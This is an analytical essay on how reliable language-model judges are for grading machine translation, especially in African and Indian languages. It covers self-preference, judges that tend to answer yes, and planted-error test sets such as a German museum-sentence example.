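Each figure comes from only about 50 answers and has a margin of error of about 10 points, so only the Chinese and Hindi results are clearly below zero. If the judge were equally strict with translations, Hindi translations would look less accurate than they are. On MMMLU, however, the same judge made Hindi questions look easier than they were, so a single correction for Hindi would not fix both errors.

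The judge in this study, M-Prometheus-14B, is a fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5-14B, one of the ten models that answered the questions. On the open questions, the judge's acceptance rate for Qwen2.5-14B's answers was 20 points lower than the reviewers', with a 95% interval from 10 to 30 points. For the other models, the judge's rate ranged from 13 points lower than the reviewers' to 4 points higher. The judge therefore underrated its own base model the most, which is the opposite of self-preference. Fine-tuning may have changed what the judge accepts, or Qwen2.5-14B may have phrased its answers in ways that were hard to grade.

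### African and Indian languages

Large translation projects already use self-judgement in languages where human checks are scarce. In *Scaling Synthetic Pre-training Data and Evaluation for Indic LLMs*, NVIDIA and AI4Bharat (2026) translated millions of English documents to train language models for India. For 12 languages, Gemma 4 31B translated each document and then scored its own translation from 0 to 100 against the English source, without a reference translation. The model rewrote any translation that scored below 75, and the new version also had to score at least 75.

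The documents came from the same English sources in every language, but the results differed widely. Of the text the project kept, 93% had passed at the first attempt in Hindi, 87% in Nepali, 67% in Tamil and 57% in Kannada. These shares leave out text that failed twice.

Either Gemma translates into Kannada much less well than into Hindi, or it judges Kannada more harshly. The pass rates alone can't show which. Suppose they are acceptance rates, and the judge rejects 60% of bad translations in both languages (its specificity). If it also accepts 95% of good translations in both (its sensitivity), correcting the pass rates for these errors gives a true accuracy of 96% in Hindi and 31% in Kannada. But if 90% of the translations are good in both languages, the same pass rates imply a sensitivity of 99% in Hindi and 59% in Kannada.

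NVIDIA and AI4Bharat acknowledge that self-preference may affect the scores. Their first human review covered 92 Hindi documents, and they say the human checks are not yet comparable across languages. A separate system translated into ten more languages, including Bodo, Santali and Sanskrit, and Gemma judged the translations. The project has not yet established how well Gemma's scores for these languages agree with those of native speakers.

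Using a judge from another model family avoids self-judgement, but the judge's acceptance rate is no easier to interpret. Al Sahili, Patras and Purver (2026), in *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation*, used such a judge to check translations of test questions into 11 languages, including Hindi and Bengali. The judge rated 99.6% of the translations as keeping the intended meaning. Other automatic checks found that 1.2% of the translations were still in English.

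If the judge assessed all of those, it must have accepted at least two-thirds of them. Text left in English keeps its meaning, so the judge may have answered its question correctly while missing that nothing had been translated. Al Sahili and colleagues did not have a bilingual reader confirm the labels, so the judge's specificity is unknown.

#### What two judges make of the same errors

*AfriScience-MT* (2026) gave two judges the same translations of scientific documents into and out of six African languages. GPT-5.5 reported an average of 0.71 accuracy errors and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite reported 4.71. Their error counts had a correlation of only 0.12, so the judges differed in more than strictness, which alone would have left them agreeing on which translations were worst. The correlation was about −0.6 for their counts of vocabulary and grammar mistakes, and 0.84 for fluency, which they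 scored directly.

A correct-or-incorrect verdict based on these counts would depend heavily on which model was the judge. If errors occurred at random at those average rates, about half of the documents would have no accuracy errors according to GPT-5.5, and fewer than 1% would have none according to Gemini. Judges can agree closely on fluency and still disagree about meaning. Without human labels, there is no way to tell which judge is closer to the truth.

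*Revisiting Metric Reliability for Fine-grained Evaluation of Machine Translation and Summarization* (2025) compared 29 automatic measures with human ratings in six Indian languages. Judges based on language models agreed best with the human ratings. But in translation, the measures as a group reflected fluency better than faithfulness to the content.

#### Too strict or too lenient

In low-resource languages, model judges are not consistently harsher or more lenient than people. In *AFRILANGTUTOR* (2026), native speakers of ten African languages usually gave language-tutoring answers higher scores than GPT-5.2 did. Their scores differed from the model's more for Yoruba and Zulu than for languages such as Amharic and Somali. By contrast, the M-GATE study of round-trip translation found that its judges were harsher than linguists in high-resource languages but not in low-resource ones. Neither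 study used binary verdicts.

In *To Lie or Not to Lie?* (2026), judges gave binary labels for whether a model had complied with or refused a request to write misinformation. They matched human annotators more than 85% of the time in most languages, but did notably worse in Igbo, where their results also varied more. Recognizing a refusal is much easier than judging whether a translation is correct, so translation verdicts in Igbo could well be even less reliable.

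Small judges can fail more completely. In *BabelJudge* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B had to choose between a response and an altered version of it. Its accuracy was 17.5 percentage points lower in Swahili than in Hindi. When the two Swahili responses were swapped, it made the same choice only 48% of the time, about as often as if it had picked at random.

The style of translated text may also affect how a model judges it. *Mitigating Translationese Bias in Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge via Disentangled Information Bottleneck* (2026) measured a bias linked to translationese, the wording typical of translations, and found it larger in low-resource languages such as Amharic and Hausa. A judge that favors such wording could be more lenient towards machine translations in the languages with the fewest people available to check them.

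#### The missing specificity figures

None of these studies reports what share of incorrect translations a judge rejects in each language. This gap partly reflects common research practice. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) reviewed 33 papers that used language models to judge text in several languages or in low-resource languages. Many of the papers used only one judge, and researchers often validated judges in only a few of the languages their papers covered.

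People can label translations consistently enough to fill the gap. For *IndicDBBench* (2026), a test of database questions in Indian languages, two native speakers of each language independently decided whether a translated question had the same meaning as the English original. They agreed on 91% of the Marathi questions, 95% of the Hindi ones and 98% of those in Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English, with kappa between 0.67 and 0.77. A third speaker settled the disagreements. A binary judge tested on those labels would probably not agree with them much more than the two speakers agreed with each other.

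Labels alone would not make the languages comparable, since a judge may reject fewer incorrect translations in Hausa than in Hindi only because the Hausa errors are subtler. A fair comparison needs the same errors in every language. Parallel incorrect translations are hard to obtain, so Fu and Liu used only correct ones.

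## Testing the judge with planted errors and altered questions

Researchers can make incorrect translations instead of searching for them. If they reverse a negation or change a date in a good human translation, the judge should reject the result. Making the same change to good Hausa, Hindi and German translations of one sentence produces parallel incorrect translations, which the multilingual studies lacked.

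This method also needs fewer bilingual annotators. Someone who speaks only Hausa can't tell whether a Hausa sentence matches its English source, but they can edit a professional's Hausa translation to reverse its meaning. Some test cases, such as an empty output, can be made without a speaker of either language.

Researchers can measure the judge's sensitivity with candidate translations that should pass and its specificity with ones that should fail. They can also change the question for the same translation to see whether the verdict depends on wording that shouldn't matter, but a judge that gives the same answer to every version can still be wrong.

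### Four tests on translated conversation

In *Evaluating Communicative Success in Machine-Translated Conversation*, Haznitrama and Oh (2026) ran both kinds of test on judges of translated film and television dialogue. Ten systems translated 5,624 short scenarios in all 12 directions between Arabic, Bengali, Indonesian and Korean. The judge answered about 16 yes-or-no questions per scenario instead of labelling the whole translation correct or incorrect. A "yes" always meant that the translation met a requirement.

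Some questions were about meaning, such as names and quantities, some were about tone and purpose, and others were about social conventions, such as the polite forms of Korean. Every system did worse on tone than on meaning, and worst on social conventions. These requirements are much stricter than a rule that forbids only changes of meaning. One Korean translation met only 2 of its 23 requirements and drew the comment that it was too cold, although a trained quality measure ranked it in the top quarter.

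The four tests were as follows:

| Test | What changes | What a good judge does |
|---|---|---|
| Removing the evidence | The text needed to answer the question is missing | Stops answering "yes" |
| Rewording | The question has new wording but the same meaning | Gives the same answer |
| Reversing the expected answer | The question asks for the opposite | Changes its answer |
| Planting a violation | The translation breaks one requirement | Changes that answer and no others |

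All three judges passed the test with missing evidence. They differed most when the expected answer was reversed.

| Judge | Answers changed by rewording | Accuracy lost when the expected answer was reversed | Planted violations caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.2% | 6.1 points | 81% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.0% | 23.7 points | 90% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 2.7% | 58.0 points | 81% |

The last column is the share of broken requirements that the judge rejects. Haznitrama and Oh call this sensitivity, but it is a specificity, measured on single requirements rather than whole translations. All three judges caught fewer violations of social conventions than of meaning.

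A judge could catch every planted violation by grading the whole translation more strictly, so the test must also show that its other answers stay the same. The paper refers readers to an appendix for this result, but the appendix reports only the share of violations caught. GPT-5.4's 90% catch rate could therefore partly reflect general strictness.

Rewording a single question rarely changes its answer, but the chance of at least one change grows with the number of questions. If the changes were independent, rewording all 16 questions would change at least one answer in 30% to 39% of scenarios. A rule that rejected a translation for any single "no" could therefore be much less stable than the individual answers.

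### Judges that tend to say yes

Reversing the expected answer cut DeepSeek's accuracy from 96.6% to 38.6%. Random confusion would have moved accuracy towards 50%, but a fall well below that means DeepSeek often gave the answer that was right for the original question. The drop would fit DeepSeek answering the original question instead of the reversed one about 62% of the time. Haznitrama and Oh ruled out DeepSeek as their main judge for this reason.

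DeepSeek's weakness may depend on the set-up. It ran with minimal reasoning effort, while GPT-5.4 ran with high effort. In the audit of Pali translations, where the judges chose between three named labels, DeepSeek V4 Pro had the best balanced accuracy of the three judges.

A translation judge that tends to answer "yes" can look lenient when asked whether a translation is correct and harsh when asked whether it is incorrect. Suppose a judge assesses 80% of translations accurately and answers "yes" to the other 20% regardless of quality, and that 70% of the translations in each group are correct. The judge would rate 76% of all the translations correct if asked the first question, but only 56% if asked the second.

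| Question | Sensitivity | Specificity | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Is this translation correct?" | 100% | 80% | 76% |
| "Does this translation contain an error that changes the meaning?" | 80% | 100% | 56% |

The judge has the same weakness with both questions, but its acceptance rate differs by 20 points between them. Asking both shows the weakness, because the judge contradicts itself on the translations it did not assess properly. A person could then check those translations.

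The number of rules in the prompt can also change a judge's verdict. In *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) asked judges whether chatbot answers broke a rule, showing the rule first alone and then in a longer list. When the verdicts differed, the judge was almost always more lenient with the list. Every model tested was less consistent with longer lists. Clearer rules and further training improved consistency, but prompting for structured reasoning did not reliably improve it.

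This may help explain why GPT-OSS-120B caught far fewer translation errors with Chopra and colleagues' longer prompt, which listed five kinds of critical error. A simple check is to plant one error, such as a reversed negation, and ask the judge about that error alone, then ask again with the full definition of a correct translation.

### What people thought of the same translations

Eleven native speakers answered a sample of Haznitrama and Oh's questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with them 75.4% of the time (kappa 0.40), and GPT-5.4 agreed with them 69.2% of the time (kappa 0.33).

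Haznitrama and Oh expected only moderate agreement because the annotators spoke the target language but not the source language, and judged without seeing the source. Depending on the language, 18% to 43% of the question types required knowledge of the source. The annotators also disagreed with each other, with pairs agreeing on 69% to 77% of the items they shared in the three languages with published figures.

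Gemini's judgments differed from the annotators' mostly in one direction. Haznitrama and Oh used the sample to estimate how many requirements in the whole data set people would have considered met.

| Target language | Met, according to Gemini | Met, estimated from human answers |
|---|---|---|
| Indonesian | 70% | 84% |
| Korean | 61% | 80% |
| Bengali | 70% | 81% |
| Arabic | 55% | 56% |

Gemini was apparently too strict in three of the four languages. Planted violations can't reveal this, because a judge that is too strict does well on candidates that should fail. The annotators may have been too lenient, since they didn't see the source and a fluent mistranslation looks fine without it. But Gemini's scores were closest to the human estimates on questions about meaning, where not seeing the source should matter a lot, so the annotators' leniency probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

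### Candidates that should pass and candidates that should fail

A test of the judge needs both correct and incorrect candidates. *KoAGE* (Kim, Jeon and Lee, 2026) used both, though its judges graded definitions rather than translations. It had 21 models define new Korean words and other models judge the answers. It tested the judges on 156 approved definitions and 410 negative controls, which they should reject. The judges were right 96% to 97% of the time.

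The judge's 96% accuracy is less informative than it seems, because most of the items were negative controls and rejecting everything would score 72%. The judge made about 23 mistakes, and if all of them were rejections of approved definitions, its sensitivity would be only 85%. Publishing sensitivity and specificity separately would show how the mistakes were divided between wrong rejections and wrong approvals.

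The judge did worse on real answers. A Korean-language expert checked 150 of its verdicts and agreed with the judge 89.3% of the time on whether a definition was exactly right (kappa = 0.77). Real answers include partly right definitions, which are harder to grade than clearly right or wrong ones.

Judges can also accept most of the candidates they should reject. *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, a project at the National University of Singapore, had 14 models judge feedback on 366 faulty computer programs. The models accepted more than 96% of the good feedback but rejected less than 25% of the bad, so a test with only good feedback would have overstated their accuracy. A model's rank in head-to-head comparisons did not predict how well it caught bad feedback.

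A company that makes AI tools for schools had the opposite problem. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Russell, 2026) describes 21 automatic judges that looked for unsafe or poor responses. At first, only 0.6% of their alarms were real. The company softened the judges' instructions, changed some of the models, and raised an alarm only if repeated runs all found a failure. These changes removed 99% of the confirmed false alarms and raised the share of alarms that were real to 49%.

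The company built one artificial test set to measure how often the judges raised alarms and another to check that they still caught the worst failures. All 21 judges caught every failure in the second set. But judges given softer instructions are likely to miss borderline failures first, and the second set couldn't reveal those misses because it contained only the worst failures.

### Whether damaged texts pick the right evaluator

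Artificial errors can also help researchers choose between evaluators, if the resulting rankings match those based on human labels. Eigler, Libovický and Hurych (2026) tested this in *LLM as a Meta-Judge* for measures that give graded scores, such as BLEU and COMET. They used a language model to rewrite human reference texts at six levels of damage, from a harmless paraphrase (level 0) to severe fabrication (level 5). A good measure should give lower scores as the damage increases.

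For each measure, Eigler and colleagues calculated two correlations: r_syn, between its scores and the absence of damage, and r_hum, between its scores and human ratings of real outputs. They then compared the two sets of results:

meta-correlation = ρ(r_hum, r_syn)

Here ρ is a rank correlation, so it depends only on the order of the measures. Suppose three measures rank A, B, C by human ratings and A, C, B by the damaged texts. The meta-correlation is then 0.5. It would be 1 if the two orders matched and −1 if one were the reverse of the other.

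The method worked well for question answering, with several meta-correlations above 0.9, but less well for translation. The ranges below cover two Llama models writing the damaged texts, with and without worked examples.

| Translation direction | Meta-correlation |
|---|---|
| Czech to Ukrainian | 0.79 to 0.95 |
| English to Hausa | 0.30 to 0.54 |
| Xhosa to Zulu | 0.45 to 0.52 |
| English to Icelandic | 0.30 to 0.51 |
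| English to Czech | 0.28 to 0.49 |

The high values for Ukrainian are partly due to a software fault. The standard version of ROUGE, one of the measures, discards Cyrillic letters, so it did badly on both the damaged texts and the real translations. This made the two rankings more alike. Including one broken judge in a test of translation judges could likewise make the test look more convincing than it is.

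The same idea could work for binary verdicts. Level 0 would measure sensitivity, and the levels that break the chosen rule for correctness would measure specificity. Acceptance rates at each level would show how severe an error must be before the judge rejects the translation. These results might not rank judges the same way human labels would, given the modest correlations for translation.

### A test set for a translation judge

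The cases below show how to test a binary judge of German-to-English translation. The prompt requires a correct translation to be in English, keep all the information in the source and preserve its meaning. Correctness depends on the source, not the reference translation.

- **Source:** *Am 14. Mai ist das Museum nicht für Gruppen geöffnet, und Karten gibt es nur an der Kasse.*
- **Reference:** "The museum is not open to groups on 14 May, and tickets are available only at the ticket desk."

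| Case | Candidate | Expected verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Valid paraphrase | "Groups cannot visit the museum on 14 May, and you can buy tickets only at the ticket desk." | correct |
| Reversed negation | "The museum is open to groups on 14 May, and tickets are available only at the ticket desk." | incorrect |
| Changed number | "The museum is not open to groups on 15 May, and tickets are available only at the ticket desk." | incorrect |
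| Omitted clause | "The museum is not open to groups on 14 May." | incorrect |
| Untranslated source | The German sentence | incorrect |
| Wrong language | "Le musée n'est pas ouvert aux groupes le 14 mai, et les billets ne sont vendus qu'à la caisse." | incorrect |
| Empty output | No text | incorrect |
| Unrelated reference, good candidate | The valid paraphrase, with the reference "The train to Leipzig leaves from platform 6." | correct |
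| Unrelated reference, matching candidate | "The train to Leipzig leaves from platform 6.", with the same sentence as the reference | incorrect |

The two cases expected to pass measure sensitivity, and the other seven measure specificity. The reversed negation and changed number are closer in wording to the reference than the valid paraphrase is, so a judge can't succeed by comparing words. Both errors also leave a plausible sentence. If the source said the museum was closed because of a fire, reversing the negation would produce an odd sentence that a judge might reject without reading the German.

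The unrelated references show whether the judge follows the source or the reference. If it follows the reference, it will reject the good paraphrase and accept the sentence about the train.

Omissions are easier to notice in a side-by-side comparison. In another paper titled *Judging the Judges*, Soumik found that five judges chose a complete response over a shortened one 88% to 100% of the time. A binary judge sees only one candidate, so it must check that candidate against the source or reference to notice an omission.

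A program can label empty outputs without a judge. Haznitrama and Oh, for example, scored 58 failed translations as zero instead of dropping them. Programs can also detect output in the wrong language, but not perfectly. When Haznitrama and Oh scored every translation their detector rejected as zero, Indonesian scores fell by 5.3 points, compared with less than half a point for each of the other three languages. They attribute the Indonesian drop to the detector's confidence threshold.

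With nine cases for each of 50 source sentences, the set would contain 450 cases per language. If human translations already exist in several languages, a program can assemble five of the nine cases for each sentence. A speaker of the target language would write or check the other four, for a total of 200 candidates. That is far fewer than the roughly 1,600 labels per translator that a search for real major errors could require.

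Researchers should report results for each type of case separately, because an average can hide a complete failure on one of them. A judge that missed every omission but caught the other six kinds of error would have a specificity of 86% on this set. Even a judge that rejects all 50 reversed negations might still miss up to about 6% of similar ones.

### Repeating the test

Running the same cases in several languages separates the judge's errors from the translator's. If a judge rejects 96% of reversed negations in German but only 70% in Hausa, the translator can't be responsible for the gap, because people planted the same error in both. The sentences still need checking, since a negation may be easier to overlook in one language than another.

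Each language should also have several prompts: a reworded question, a reversed question and one with the instructions in another language. Researchers who adjust the prompt to improve the results need new cases for the final test. Google's Chrome for Developers guide *Set up a basic judge model (part 1)* similarly recommends aligning a pass-or-fail judge with human labels, then testing it on new inputs.

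According to *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026), Google's October 2026 guidance on auditing judges recommends running the judge repeatedly on the same output, comparing it with human experts using a measure that corrects for chance agreement, and using more than one judge. Neither repeated runs nor reworded questions can expose a judge that is consistently wrong.

#### Switching judges

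Using a judge from another model family is a common way to avoid self-preference, but it can introduce a new bias. Kim and colleagues used Claude Opus 5 to grade most models' definitions and GPT-5.6 to grade those from Claude models. If GPT-5.6 were more lenient than Claude Opus 5, the Claude models would look better than they are. Having both judges label some of the same answers can reveal such a difference. On 300 answers from Claude Sonnet 5, the two judges chose the same grade, out of three possible grades, about 80% of the time.

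In another task, Opus 5 was four points more generous than GPT-5.6 to words invented by Claude models. Kim and colleagues consider this gap no larger than the ordinary disagreement between the judges. Without the same comparison for words from unrelated models, the gap could reflect self-preference or general leniency.

Haznitrama and Oh could make a better comparison because Gemini 3.1 Pro judged both its own translations and those of other models. Gemini scored its own translations 0.3 points higher than Grok 4.3 did and 2.4 points lower than DeepSeek V4 Pro did. Haznitrama and Oh concluded that Gemini showed no self-preference.

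But Gemini scored translations by two weaker models 10 to 22 points lower than those judges did. So, relative to the other judges, it was about 8 to 22 points more lenient toward its own translations than toward the weaker models' translations.

Gemini's translations had fewer faults, which may explain this result without self-preference, since a strict judge and a lenient one disagree mainly about faulty translations. By Gemini's own scoring, its translations met 90% of the requirements, compared with about 77% for the weaker models' translations. If the gap between the judges shrank in proportion to the faults, Gemini should still have scored its own translations about 4 to 10 points lower than the other judges did. This rough calculation leaves some self-preference possible.

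Gemini did not seem to favour other Gemini models when judging. It scored Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite only 0.6 points above Qwen3.5 Flash, while the gap was 2.7 points with GPT-5.4 as judge and 2.8 with DeepSeek. However, Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote the questions that every judge answered. If those questions suited the way Gemini models translate, switching judges would not reveal it.

### What planted errors miss

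Planted errors are often easier to catch than real ones. That may be one reason GPT-4o did much better on SynCED-EnDe, which includes artificially altered translations, than on the data from WMT's 2021 competition.

For the same reason, researchers should not use a judge's specificity on planted errors to correct its acceptance rate. Suppose 40% of a translator's translations are correct, and the judge accepts 95% of those. It rejects 95% of planted errors but only 60% of the translator's real errors. The judge will then accept 62% of all the translations, and correcting that rate with the specificity on planted errors gives an estimated accuracy of 63%, which is slightly further from the true 40%. Correcting it with the 60% specificity on real errors would give 40%.

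Another problem is that a language model writing the test cases may make the same mistakes as the judge. A model that thinks the German verb *vorverlegen* ("move to an earlier time") means "postpone" may write "The committee has postponed the meeting" as a correct translation. A judge from the same model family may share the misunderstanding and accept the translation, and the test would then count a wrong verdict as right. Eigler and colleagues consider this problem most serious when the same model writes the damaged texts and judges them.

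Starting from a human reference reduces this risk, because the model can paraphrase the English or plant errors in it without interpreting the German. But it may still plant only the kinds of error it can recognise. Its real translation mistakes include some it can't recognise, and these matter most when it judges its own translations.

Having both people and models from several families plant the errors can reveal part of the problem. If a judge catches 95% of the errors its own family planted but 80% of those that people planted, its own family's errors are probably too easy for it. Similar catch rates for every source would be more reassuring, but different families can share blind spots. Podkopaev (2026), in *When LLM judges agree, should we believe them?*, recommends giving less weight to judges whose outputs are highly correlated. Real errors confirmed by bilingual readers are still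 necessary. Even a few dozen would show whether the judge does much worse on them than on planted ones.
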